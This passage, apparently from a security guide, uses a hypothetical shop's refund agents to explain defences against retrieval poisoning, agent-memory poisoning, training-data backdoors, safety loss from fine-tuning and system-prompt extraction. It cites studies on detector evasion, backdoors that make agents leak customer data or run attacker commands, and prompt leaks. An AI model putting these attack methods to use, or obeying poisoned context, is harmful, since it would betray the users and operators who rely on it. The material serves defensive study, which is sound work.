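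Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's original texts and changed nothing else. The search still found 93% of them. A detector called RAGuard, which had missed 19% of the poisoned texts, now missed 76%.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many clean passages the detector removed at the setting it would use in practice. An operator needs that number because a detector that removes every poisoned notice but also removes the returns policy one time in four would make the refund system useless. Kumar and Sahaym built their own detector and report that an attacker who knew about it got 98% of poisoned documents past it, so they do not recommend it.

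### Documents the customer may not read

Besides taking in false text, a collection can leak confidential text. The shop might keep its guidance on spotting refund fraud in the same collection as the returns policy, and the retrieval agent's key gives access to both. A customer who asks what the shop checks before paying a refund could then receive a summary of the fraud guidance.

Dehghantanha compares this to insecure direct object reference, an old flaw in web applications in which a site returns any record whose number the visitor supplies, without checking whether the visitor may see it. In a retrieval system the customer does not need a number, because the search looks for the relevant document on the customer's behalf, which makes the retrieval agent another confused deputy.

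Shared stores can also expose one customer's data to another. If notes about all customers sit in one index, a search for "cracked kettle, photographs sent" may return another customer's note, because similar complaints have similar vectors. The shop should limit every search to the signed-in customer's notes and take the customer's identity from the delegated token, since a model could copy the wrong customer number from a message. If the shop stores replies to save computation, it must never send one customer a reply that used another customer's records.

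### Filtering before or after the search

To apply permissions, a system can either search only the passages the customer may read, or search everything and then discard the rest.

Filtering results after the search is simple to add to an existing index, but it can leave too few passages. Suppose a customer is allowed to read 5% of the collection and the search returns ten passages. If permission is unrelated to relevance, the chance that none survives the filter is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The retrieval agent would then report that it had found nothing, although the eleventh result might be an answer the customer is allowed to read. Restricted text has also already passed through the search and perhaps the reranker, so it may appear in their logs, and it reaches the model if the filter fails.

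Filtering first avoids these problems and returns the ten best passages that the customer may read. However, large indexes use shortcuts to avoid comparing the question with every passage, and a narrow filter can make those shortcuts slower or cause them to miss good matches. The index also needs a permission label on every passage, and the labels go out of date. If staff restrict a document at noon and the index updates at midnight, customers can still find the old copy for twelve hours.

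Filtering first is better for the shop, with a second check against the document server just before insertion to catch recent changes. If there are only a few classes of reader, a separate index for each is safer still. The shop could keep the fraud guidance in an index that the retrieval agent's key cannot open.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Software can often recover text from its embedding vector, even though a person can't read the vector. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, given access to the embedding model. They also recovered full names from clinical notes. Longer texts were recovered less exactly, but a name and a complaint fit easily into 32 tokens.

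A stolen index is therefore close to a stolen document collection, even if the thief gets only the vectors. The shop should protect the index and its backups with the same access rules and encryption as the documents. When it deletes a customer's record, it must also delete the record's vectors.

### Why agent memory is harder to protect

Unlike most documents, a memory note has no recorded author, version or approved copy unless the software adds them. The agent writes the note, often by summarising a conversation that included other people's text, and the summary may not record who made a claim. No staff member reads the note before an agent relies on it.

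Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, distinguish two common designs for agent memory. In one, the model calls a tool to save a note. In the other, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. That program may run after the conversation ends, when it is too late to block the text that influenced its selection.

Errors also spread between memory records. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put a false instruction into a single tool result and followed it through later sessions. The agent retrieved the poisoned note, acted on it, and saved a new record that repeated the poison. When the researchers refined the poison to suit a memory system called A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these new records. Deleting the original note would have left them in place.

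### How often memory poisoning works

An early attack called MINJA let ordinary users plant false records in an agent's memory without special access. In the reported tests, they succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the records then led to wrong results in over 70% of attempts on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests mostly started with little in memory, so the agent had few genuine records to retrieve instead.

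They repeated the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records, trying to make it return one patient's data for another. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. After they added six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to 7% and 0%. The test was very small, with one pair of patients and 50 variations of the attack. The agent also chose memories by counting differences in spelling, which few modern systems do. But the effect is large, and it matches the finding that correct passages protect a document collection.

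*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories pushed between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Notes from tools or other agents did more damage than notes from users. At the shop, although the customer has more reason to lie, this makes the retrieval agent's summaries a riskier source for memory than the customer's messages.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models against an attacker who controls only a document that the assistant reads. The attacker tried to plant false memories about either the assistant's general behaviour or actions it might take with tools. Where the model saved its own notes, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about behaviour and 91.5% of those about actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. The effect of a stored false memory depended heavily on what the user asked about next.

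| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: system retrieves the memory | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Behaviour: model then uses it | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Actions: system retrieves the memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Actions: model then uses it | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Across six models, the attack succeeded at every stage, from the document to the final action, in 3% to 66% of related tasks and no more than 5% of unrelated ones. A false note about kettles would therefore probably do nothing until someone asked about a kettle. This makes poisoned notes hard to find by sampling ordinary conversations.

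Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. Because they had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, this shows that the weakness exists in real products but not how often an attacker would succeed. They cite a February 2026 Microsoft report of people already planting recommendations in assistants' memories for profit.

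### When the success rates fall

*MemoryDojo* has the best evidence on long-term use. It covers 155 task sequences and five memory systems, mainly on GPT-5.6 Luna. When memory started empty and all the tasks were of one kind, the refined poison affected 9% to 46% of later tasks. In tests closer to normal use, with mixed tasks and about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory, it affected 0% to 5%.

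Those percentages are per task, and a long-running agent does many tasks. In a system called Memora, the poison affected 5% of later tasks but caused harm at least once in 45% of task sequences. For the payment agent, one bad refund in twenty would still be a serious fault.

The design of the memory system mattered as much as its contents. Mem0, which extracts short facts from a conversation, failed to store the unrefined poison in about 39% of cases. Graphiti stored it nearly every time but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. Letta did badly in the mixed tests that began with an empty memory, retrieving the poison for 56% of later tasks. With the earlier conversations in place, that fell to 8%, and none of those retrievals led to harm. These results don't support a ranking of the products, because changing the starting conditions reversed Letta's position.

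Simple measures, such as removing duplicate text from an agent's memory, can stop some attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times.

There is much less evidence about systems like the shop's, in which several agents pass work to each other. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that tests of memory attacks mostly involved a single agent and less often covered threats that unfold over a long time.

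### Controlling what enters the collection

The most direct protection is an allow-list of sources for each kind of question. The shop can allow only its own approved policy for questions about refund eligibility, and allow suppliers' notices for questions about how products work. A false notice about refunds could then rank first in its own index without being used in a refund decision. An allow-list does not help if an allowed source is wrong, so support staff's access to the policy still matters.

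Provenance makes such rules enforceable. Every passage should carry its source document, version, author, date and permissions, and keep them through splitting, ranking and summarising. The import software must fill in these details from the account that uploaded the document. Kumar and Sahaym assume that an attacker controls everything a document states about itself, so a notice that names the returns manager as its author is not evidence that the manager wrote it.

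The retrieval agent should also return the passage's identifier with its summary. Code can then reject a refund supported only by a supplier's notice, regardless of the summary's wording. As with tool definitions, a hash can show that an approved document has changed.

New documents can wait in quarantine before they enter the live index, while software runs a few hundred stored customer questions against a test copy and lists the ones whose answers change. A notice about cleaning kettles should not change answers about refunds, and if it does, a person should read it. This test doesn't have to recognize poisoned text, so it avoids some of the problems of detectors, but it can only catch changes to the stored questions. Quarantine also delays urgent notices such as safety recalls, so the shop needs a faster route for those, with a named approver.

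### Controlling what the agent remembers

The shop cannot have a person approve every memory note, so code has to do most of the work. One approach is to let the model write only the content of a note and have software fill in the rest:

```json
{
  "customer": "customer-4821",
  "claim": "Photographs of the damage sent",
  "source": "customer message",
  "verified": false,
  "derived_from": [],
  "first_recorded": "2026-12-05",
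  "expires": "2027-01-04"
}
```

The software changes "verified" to true only after it finds the photographs in the shop's files. Until then, no agent may use the note to justify a payment. Notes that would affect other customers, such as "all kettles from this supplier are faulty", should go to a member of staff, because a false one could cost far more than a false note about one order.

Instructing the model not to save memories from outside documents is a weaker form of write approval. Pulipaka and colleagues tested system prompts with this instruction. One carefully tuned version cut the storage rate of false behaviour memories to 6% on Kimi K2.6 and almost to zero on several other models. When the attacker adapted to the defence, the rate rose to 65% on Kimi but stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shop could add such a prompt to the checks in code after testing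 it on its own model.

Sunil and colleagues tried giving each memory a trust score and ignoring memories that scored below a threshold. They found the threshold hard to set, because the system rejected every entry if it was too strict and missed subtle attacks if it was too loose. They also proposed lowering each memory's score as it aged, so that poisoned entries would lose influence on their own.

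This expiry limits how long a bad note can do harm, but true notes expire just as quickly, and copying can get around the limit. If an agent reads a 29-day-old note and saves a new one that repeats it, the claim lasts another 30 days. The "derived_from" field lets the software give every copy the original's expiry date. It also lets staff find every note derived from a bad one.

### Answering by vote

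All of these controls try to keep false text out of the context. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method, RobustRAG, that limits how much false text can change the answer once it gets in. The model answers the question separately from each passage, or from each small group of passages, and software combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but cannot affect how the model reads the others.

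For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the software can count votes from the retrieved passages. Suppose the search returns ten passages about whether a certain kettle has an automatic cut-off. Seven support "yes", one supports "no" and two support neither. With each poisoned passage, an attacker can at most replace one that supports "yes" with one that supports "no".

| Supporters replaced | Yes | No | Abstain | Result |
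|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Tie |

Each replacement takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, so it cuts the lead by two. If the leader has S votes, the runner-up has O, and the attacker replaces r passages, the answer is safe when S − O > 2r. Here the lead is 6, so the answer is safe after two replacements (6 > 4) but not three. Xiang and colleagues state the same bound differently, requiring the lead among the remaining clean passages to be greater than the number of poisoned ones. After two replacements, the clean passages give 5 votes to 1, and that lead of 4 is greater than 2.

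The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker controls no more than r of the retrieved passages. One long document can produce several passages after splitting, so the shop should allow one vote per source.
- The model gives the same answer each time it reads the same clean passage.
- The software can tell when two answers agree, which is easy for "yes" and "no" but hard for paragraphs.
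- The original majority was right. The bound shows only that the attacker cannot change the answer.

RobustRAG handles free text by voting on keywords or on the probability of each next word. On one set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could guarantee a correct answer under attack for only 38% of the questions. In attacks the researchers ran, it cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The main tests assumed one poisoned passage in ten and used models several generations old.

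RobustRAG has drawbacks that the 71% figure does not reflect. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that it loses accuracy in ordinary use and performs poorly on long answers, because reducing passages to keywords and word probabilities discards much of their content. Facts that appear in only one passage are especially likely to be lost. The method also needs a separate model call for each passage or group of passages.

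ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of more reliable sources. It gives the model the full text of that set, which preserves more information, but contradictions are hard to judge automatically. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt this kind of filter, it discarded 42% of clean documents and took about seven seconds per question on a desktop processor. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples many small sets of passages and looks for the point around which most of them cluster, which again assumes that poisoned passages are a minority.

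Voting could help the shop answer questions about products, where manuals, notices and reviews give independent evidence. It cannot protect the refund rule, because only the returns policy has the authority to set it. The policy is still right even if ten passages contradict it, so the shop should have the retrieval agent read the approved version directly.

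## Training and fine-tuning data

Deleting a bad training example does not change a model that has already learned from it, whereas the shop's agents stop reading a false notice once staff delete it from the document collection. Training makes many small changes to the model's weights, and nobody can reliably find and reverse the changes that came from one example. Staff usually have to retrain the model without that example.

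### Four kinds of training data

Developers first pretrain a model, teaching it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on examples, such as customers' questions with good answers. Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with a record of which one a rater preferred. Logged agent runs record what an agent read and did during a task, and developers increasingly use them to train cheaper agents.

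| Data | Who can contribute | Who can inspect it | How hard its effect is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who can post on the web | The model's developer, though there is too much to read | Very hard: the developer may have to start again, and the shop can only change models |
| Fine-tuning examples | Data team; customers, through their messages | Data team, in full | Moderate: fine-tune the original model again on a corrected set |
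| Preference data | Paid raters; customers, if the shop asks them to rate replies | Whoever collects it, though a dishonest rating can look like a matter of taste | Moderate: repeat the preference training and everything after it |
| Logged agent runs | The agents; anyone whose web page, notice or tool output they read | The shop, though runs are long | Moderate, once staff have found the bad runs |

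The shop has supplied only fine-tuning examples so far. It depends on another company for the rest of its model's training.

### How a poisoned example changes a model

For each token in an example's answer, the training software computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token the model gave a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one it gave 50% has a loss of 0.7. The software then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, without checking whether the answer is true or safe.

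Suppose 100 of the shop's fine-tuning conversations mention an invented product code, and in each one the refund goes through without an order check. Training on them pushes the model's weights towards linking that code with approval. The other conversations never mention the code, so they do little to weaken the link. The result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Staff who test the model with ordinary requests will see it follow the shop's procedures.

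General degradation is easier to notice because it affects ordinary requests too. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power law of the percentage of training text that is poisoned. Bias needs no trigger either, but testers have to ask about the right subject to find it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models to favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus.

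### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), then the largest study of pretraining poisoning. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

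The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For documents of the same average length, that would mean about 7,000 poisoned documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. Larger models would be harder to poison because they are trained on more data. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant, larger models lose that protection, while the growing amount of web text gives an attacker more places to put the documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset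 the extra clean text.

In fine-tuning, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were also enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch into German after a trigger with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, raising it cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

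The study's pretraining backdoors produced gibberish or a change of language, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or add flaws to code. The study left unclear whether the pattern would hold above 13 billion parameters and whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers put the documents into the data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could do so. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

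### Later tests

To test whether an outsider could get text into pretraining data through public comments, Graf and colleagues simulated comments on pages from a public web crawl. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so placing 250 comments would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting could produce that much spam. Text in adverts did not get through because the crawler's plain text left it out.

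In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's program on the user's computer. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained the models as agents on clean data. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur in normal work, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 10.5% for a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads.

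With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. This shows that poisoned pretraining data can affect an agent's actions, but the effect was far weaker than that of 250 documents in the gibberish tests. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data mattered.

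The evidence on model size also conflicts. The file-path backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In Graf and colleagues' tests, larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning, with about 40% remaining at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. The researchers planted different things in different models, all far smaller than the leading ones.

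In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the percentage of poisoned examples did matter. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, removed every answer that mentioned the target, and fine-tuned other models on the remaining short answers. These models still picked up the preference. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40%. That test had no trigger, so the clean examples may have diluted the preference, whereas they would not weaken a link to a rare phrase.

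### Poisoned agent runs

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for simulated retail tasks much like the shop's. They used about 4,000 samples from successful agent runs, after altering some so that a trigger would make the agent send customer data to an outside server. The trained agent leaked data in 97% of tasks with 100 altered samples, in 1% with 80, and in none with 40.

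In another experiment, the researchers poisoned the training data indirectly by placing instructions to leak data in the output of a tool that a stronger agent used while producing the runs. The runs in which the stronger agent complied became training examples for a smaller agent. The same instructions worked on the smaller agent 17% of the time before training and every time afterwards. A prompt injection that succeeds while an agent is generating training data can therefore have a lasting effect on the model trained on that data.

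The poisoned agent also completed 44% of its tasks, compared with 23% before fine-tuning, because most of the runs it was trained on were good examples. Staff comparing the two on ordinary work would have chosen the poisoned one. These models are now old, but direct poisoning worked equally well at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so size alone gave no protection.

If the shop trains its next model on the refund system's logs, a supplier's notice that misled an agent this year could influence the new weights. The shop should exclude runs that relied on unapproved sources or ended in a disputed refund. It should also check every tool call in the runs it keeps, because a run can leak data and still end with the right refund.

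### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and clean data in a later stage might erase poison from an earlier one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then deactivated it. But *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that an attack using poisoned reasoning examples largely survived.

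| Source | Poisoned data | Clean training that followed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | 100 examples of the opposite behaviour | Fell below 30% |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning examples | Preference training on harmless answers | Backdoor deactivated |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Reasoning examples | More fine-tuning | 81% to 80% |
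| *Thought-Transfer* | Reasoning examples | Preference training | 60% to 51% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Agent runs | Reinforcement learning, which rewarded completed tasks | 99.7% to 99.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining text | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% to 92.7% |

Clean training worked best when it directly opposed the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues' backdoor made the model answer in German, and their corrective examples answered German questions in English. By contrast, Boisvert and colleagues rewarded the agent for finishing its task, which it could do while leaking data. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't be sure of choosing the right corrective examples.

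Further training can even strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that were almost inactive after fine-tuning and became stronger during harmless reinforcement learning. Less than 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. The shop should therefore repeat its safety tests after every stage of training.

### Losing safety behaviour by accident

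Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even without an attacker or harmful examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The models then complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

The models' middle layers still produced a signal to refuse, but by the last layers a signal to comply was stronger. This helps explain why a few safety examples restored the refusals. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, reduced the early damage but protected less as the amount of data grew.

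Random examples did about as much damage as examples chosen because they conflicted with safety training. The choice of examples can still matter, according to earlier work cited in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). That paper studies harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses. Under some conditions, training the model to answer them can also make it answer harmful ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports weaker safety in two older 7-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning on maths, sentiment or code, and a larger drop when the data included harmful samples.

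The shop's old support conversations probably contain very few refusals, so it should add examples of requests that the agents must decline. These studies measured how models respond to harmful requests from users. A model that still refuses those requests may have become more likely to follow instructions hidden in a supplier's notice, so the shop needs to test for both problems.

### Leakage of private examples

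The support conversations contain names, addresses and complaints, and a fine-tuned model may repeat some of them to other customers. Attackers can also reconstruct details of a model's training data by analysing its outputs. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US and foreign agencies, calls this model inversion.

Unlike a database, a model's weights cannot check who is requesting a record. The guidance recommends replacing personal details with realistic false ones before training. It also covers differential privacy, which adds noise to mathematically limit what anyone can learn about the data, with some loss of accuracy. The shop should mask personal details before training, because deleting a customer's record afterwards does not change the weights.

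### Protecting the data after collection

Some protections can show whether somebody changed the data after the shop collected it. Others can help when the data was already bad when a customer, supplier or website provided it.

| Protection | Change after collection | Bad at its source |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Show who changed what | Help staff find everything from a bad source |
| Hashes | Detect the change | No help |
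| Signed dataset versions | Detect the change and identify the signer | No help |
| Separate contributors and approvers | Make an insider's change harder | Help if the approver recognises the problem |
| Deduplication | Little help | Removes repeated copies |
| Outlier screening | May flag unusual additions | May flag unusual examples |
| Held-out behaviour tests | Detect effects that the tests cover | Detect effects that the tests cover |
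| Retraining from a clean version | Removes the effect | Removes the effect, if a clean version exists |

The NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it has changed. For each conversation, the shop could record its date, who exported it, what the masking software altered and which dataset versions include it. If staff later learn that a group of customers made false claims, they can find every dataset version that includes their conversations.

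The guidance also advises that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, and that software should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails. If someone edits one conversation in the archive, the dataset's hash no longer matches the signed one, so training doesn't start. The signing key must be stored separately from the archive, or an intruder who reached the archive could also sign the altered version.

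A dishonest member of the data team could still add bad conversations before anyone signs. The shop can reduce this risk by having one person propose additions and another approve and sign them. The approver should review only the changes since the last version, because a person can read 60 new conversations carefully but probably not all 4,000.

Hashes also help protect datasets that are lists of web addresses. When a site's domain expires, somebody else can buy it and replace the content. The NSA estimates that gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and only $60 for one image dataset. If the list includes a hash of each original file, the download software can reject any file that has changed.

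### When the source itself is bad

A false statement that a customer made in the original conversation will still pass a hash check. Web crawls are harder to verify because they have no approved original to compare against. The NSA suggests trusting an item only when it appears on many different sites. This would work against one compromised website, but someone who posted a false claim in comments across thousands of sites could make it look widely accepted.

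The guidance also describes edits timed to enter Wikipedia's twice-monthly snapshots before volunteers can reverse them. It cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Capturing articles in random order, or holding edits for review before including them in a snapshot, would make such edits harder to time.

Deduplication stops one person from gaining influence by sending the same message hundreds of times, and it reduces the risk that a model memorizes particular examples. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, it did not affect how many comments survived. It would probably also do little against Hu and colleagues' poisoned data, since they varied its topics and style.

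Outlier screening looks for examples that differ from the rest. Boisvert and colleagues tested four screening models on the retail runs that a compromised tool had poisoned. The best model flagged 20.8% of the poisoned samples but also 50.3% of the harmless ones, mostly because retail conversations contain addresses and card numbers. Removing everything it flagged would have left 158 of the 200 poisoned samples, more than the 100 that had been enough in the direct test.

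Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data. *Phantom Transfer* challenges that view. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, including a judge model given an exact description of how the attack worked and another model that paraphrased every answer. None consistently stopped the attack. But every example in the main tests was poisoned, which is more like buying a whole dataset from a dishonest supplier than collecting conversations from thousands of customers.

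The NSA also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. The 250-document result casts doubt on this advice for backdoors, because 20 times as much clean text did not prevent them. The advice is better suited to attacks that degrade the model generally or instil broad preferences, since their strength depends more on the percentage of data that is poisoned.

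### Testing the result and starting again

Held-out tests use requests that the contributors have never seen and that staff keep out of the training set. Standard ability tests are not enough, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones after pretraining. The shop should test whole refund cases and check the tool calls as well as the replies. If the tests include real supplier names, product codes and file paths, they have some chance of including a trigger that occurs in ordinary work. They will probably miss a rare phrase known only to the attacker, and searching the finished weights for backdoors is a separate task.

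According to the NSA, a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to indicate an attack, while a gradual one usually means that the incoming requests have changed. This distinction helps detect attacks that degrade performance, but a backdoor may cause no change until somebody uses the trigger.

If staff find poisoned conversations, they should return to the original open-weight model and fine-tune it on the last dataset version without those conversations. Continuing to train the affected model would remove the hidden behaviour only if the clean examples happened to oppose it. Staff should also check the earlier dataset version, because it may contain smaller amounts of the same poison.

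This does not help if the poison was in the pretraining text, since every model the shop fine-tunes from the pretrained weights could inherit the backdoor. The NSA advises asking model providers to certify that their training data contains nothing known to be compromised, but this would not cover poison that nobody has found. *Agents of Chaos* cautions that signatures, hashes and lineage records do not by themselves establish safe behaviour. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control an agent's actions, for instance through least privilege and human approval of risky steps, than to guarantee clean data. The shop's £150 rule is one such control.

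## System prompts and instruction files

The shop can change how an agent behaves by editing its system prompt, without retraining it. The edit takes effect with the next request, and a developer can reverse it in minutes. This makes the prompt a convenient place for rules but also an attractive target, because an intruder's edit would take effect just as quickly. An outsider who can't edit the prompt may still be able to add text alongside it in the agent's context.

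### What the model receives

Between them, the shop's four agents may receive seven kinds of text.

| Text | Example | Who writes it | Authority it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Never promise a refund before the payment agent confirms it | Lead developer | Highest |
| Developer rules | Format for messages between agents | Developers | Just below the system prompt |
| Project instruction file | House style for replies | Anyone who can change the code repository | Depends on the role the software gives it |
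| Skill | Steps for handling damaged goods | Support staff, or a stranger who shared it | Depends on the role the software gives it |
| User message | Complaint about a cracked kettle | Customer | Can make requests within the rules above |
| Retrieved text | Supplier's notice | Suppliers and support staff | None |
| Tool result | Confirmation that a refund went through | Payment company | None |

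A project instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, contains standing guidance for any agent that works in a code repository. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one type of task. The agent usually sees a short description of each skill and loads the rest when a task seems to need it.

A text's message role doesn't always match its purpose. In Codex, project instruction files enter the context as a user message, so they carry the same weight as the user's own request. An agent may load a skill by reading a file, the same way it reads a supplier's notice, but it should follow only the skill.

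### The order of authority

*AutoPI* (2026) represents the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data, which consists of retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, memory and messages from sub-agents. A well-trained model follows s and u and ignores any instructions in d. If s and u conflict, the model should follow s, so a customer can't extend a returns period set in the system prompt by asking.

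Developers teach models this order with training examples in which a less privileged text contradicts a more privileged one, an approach OpenAI researchers described in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". A model trained this way tends to follow the order, but isn't guaranteed to. Chat formats mark each role's text with tokens that work only because training has linked them to certain behaviour. An operating system applies a file permission the same way every time, whereas a model may react differently to an instruction in an unfamiliar language or layout. The shop's own fine-tuning may also have made the model less likely to follow the order.

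A model can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users sometimes want it to follow them, as when a staff member asks an agent to do everything on a list. The model has to determine which instructions the request covers, and it can make mistakes.

### Whether a prompt can stay secret

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that an AI agent with only an ordinary user's access recovered the full or nearly full system prompts of 41 commercial models. The agent learned by trial and error which approaches worked.

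*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that existing extraction methods did worse on longer and more structured prompts, and when only part of the output was visible. This limited visibility should help protect the prompt of the shop's payment agent, whose output customers never see directly. But the paper's most realistic test prompts, those of commercial services, came from public collections of leaked prompts, so length and structure had evidently not kept them secret.

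Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Within hours, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published a 2,195-line file that supposedly contained its system prompt. The security vendor Penligent notes that there is no public evidence of a break-in at Anthropic, so the text may well have come from the model's own output. Such copies are hard to verify because a model can invent plausible text, but sometimes an official version exists for comparison. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, links to both the prompt Anthropic published for that model and Pliny's copy.

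### Property or public knowledge

An operator may have good reason to treat a prompt as valuable property, since it can take months to refine and a competitor could copy it in an afternoon. An attacker who has read it also knows which rules to work around. Operators can slow copying by blocking replies that contain the prompt and limiting repeated questions.

The alternative is to assume that the prompt will leak. SecureFlag, a security training company, advises designing systems as if users can discover all hidden context. The extraction results support this for anything on which security depends. The shop can still keep its prompt unpublished, provided that a leak would cost it only some good wording. Suppose a developer reviews an early draft of the orchestrator's prompt with this in mind:

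| Content of the draft | What a customer who read it could do | Better place |
|---|---|---|
| A key for the payment company's test system | Use the key | Secrets store |
| Staff approve refunds over £150 | Split a large claim into smaller ones | Code, with a daily limit as well |
| Three claims in a month suggest fraud | Stop at two | Fraud-checking code that returns only "pass" or "refer" |
| Apologise once and keep replies short | Copy the shop's style | The prompt |

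OWASP has widened its advice in the same direction. According to the security company Invicti, the "system prompt leakage" entry in OWASP's 2025 list became "hidden context exposure" in 2026. SecureFlag explains that the new entry also covers developer instructions, retrieved policy text and tool schemas. The wider scope suits agents better, because the shop's fraud guidance or tool definitions could help a fraudster more than the orchestrator's prompt would.

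The new entry also includes context that an attacker infers or reconstructs. A customer who claims £149 and then £151 can discover the approval threshold without extracting any of the prompt. Exposure is a security problem only when the text reveals secrets, policy logic or other details that make an attack materially easier.

### Altered instruction files and skills

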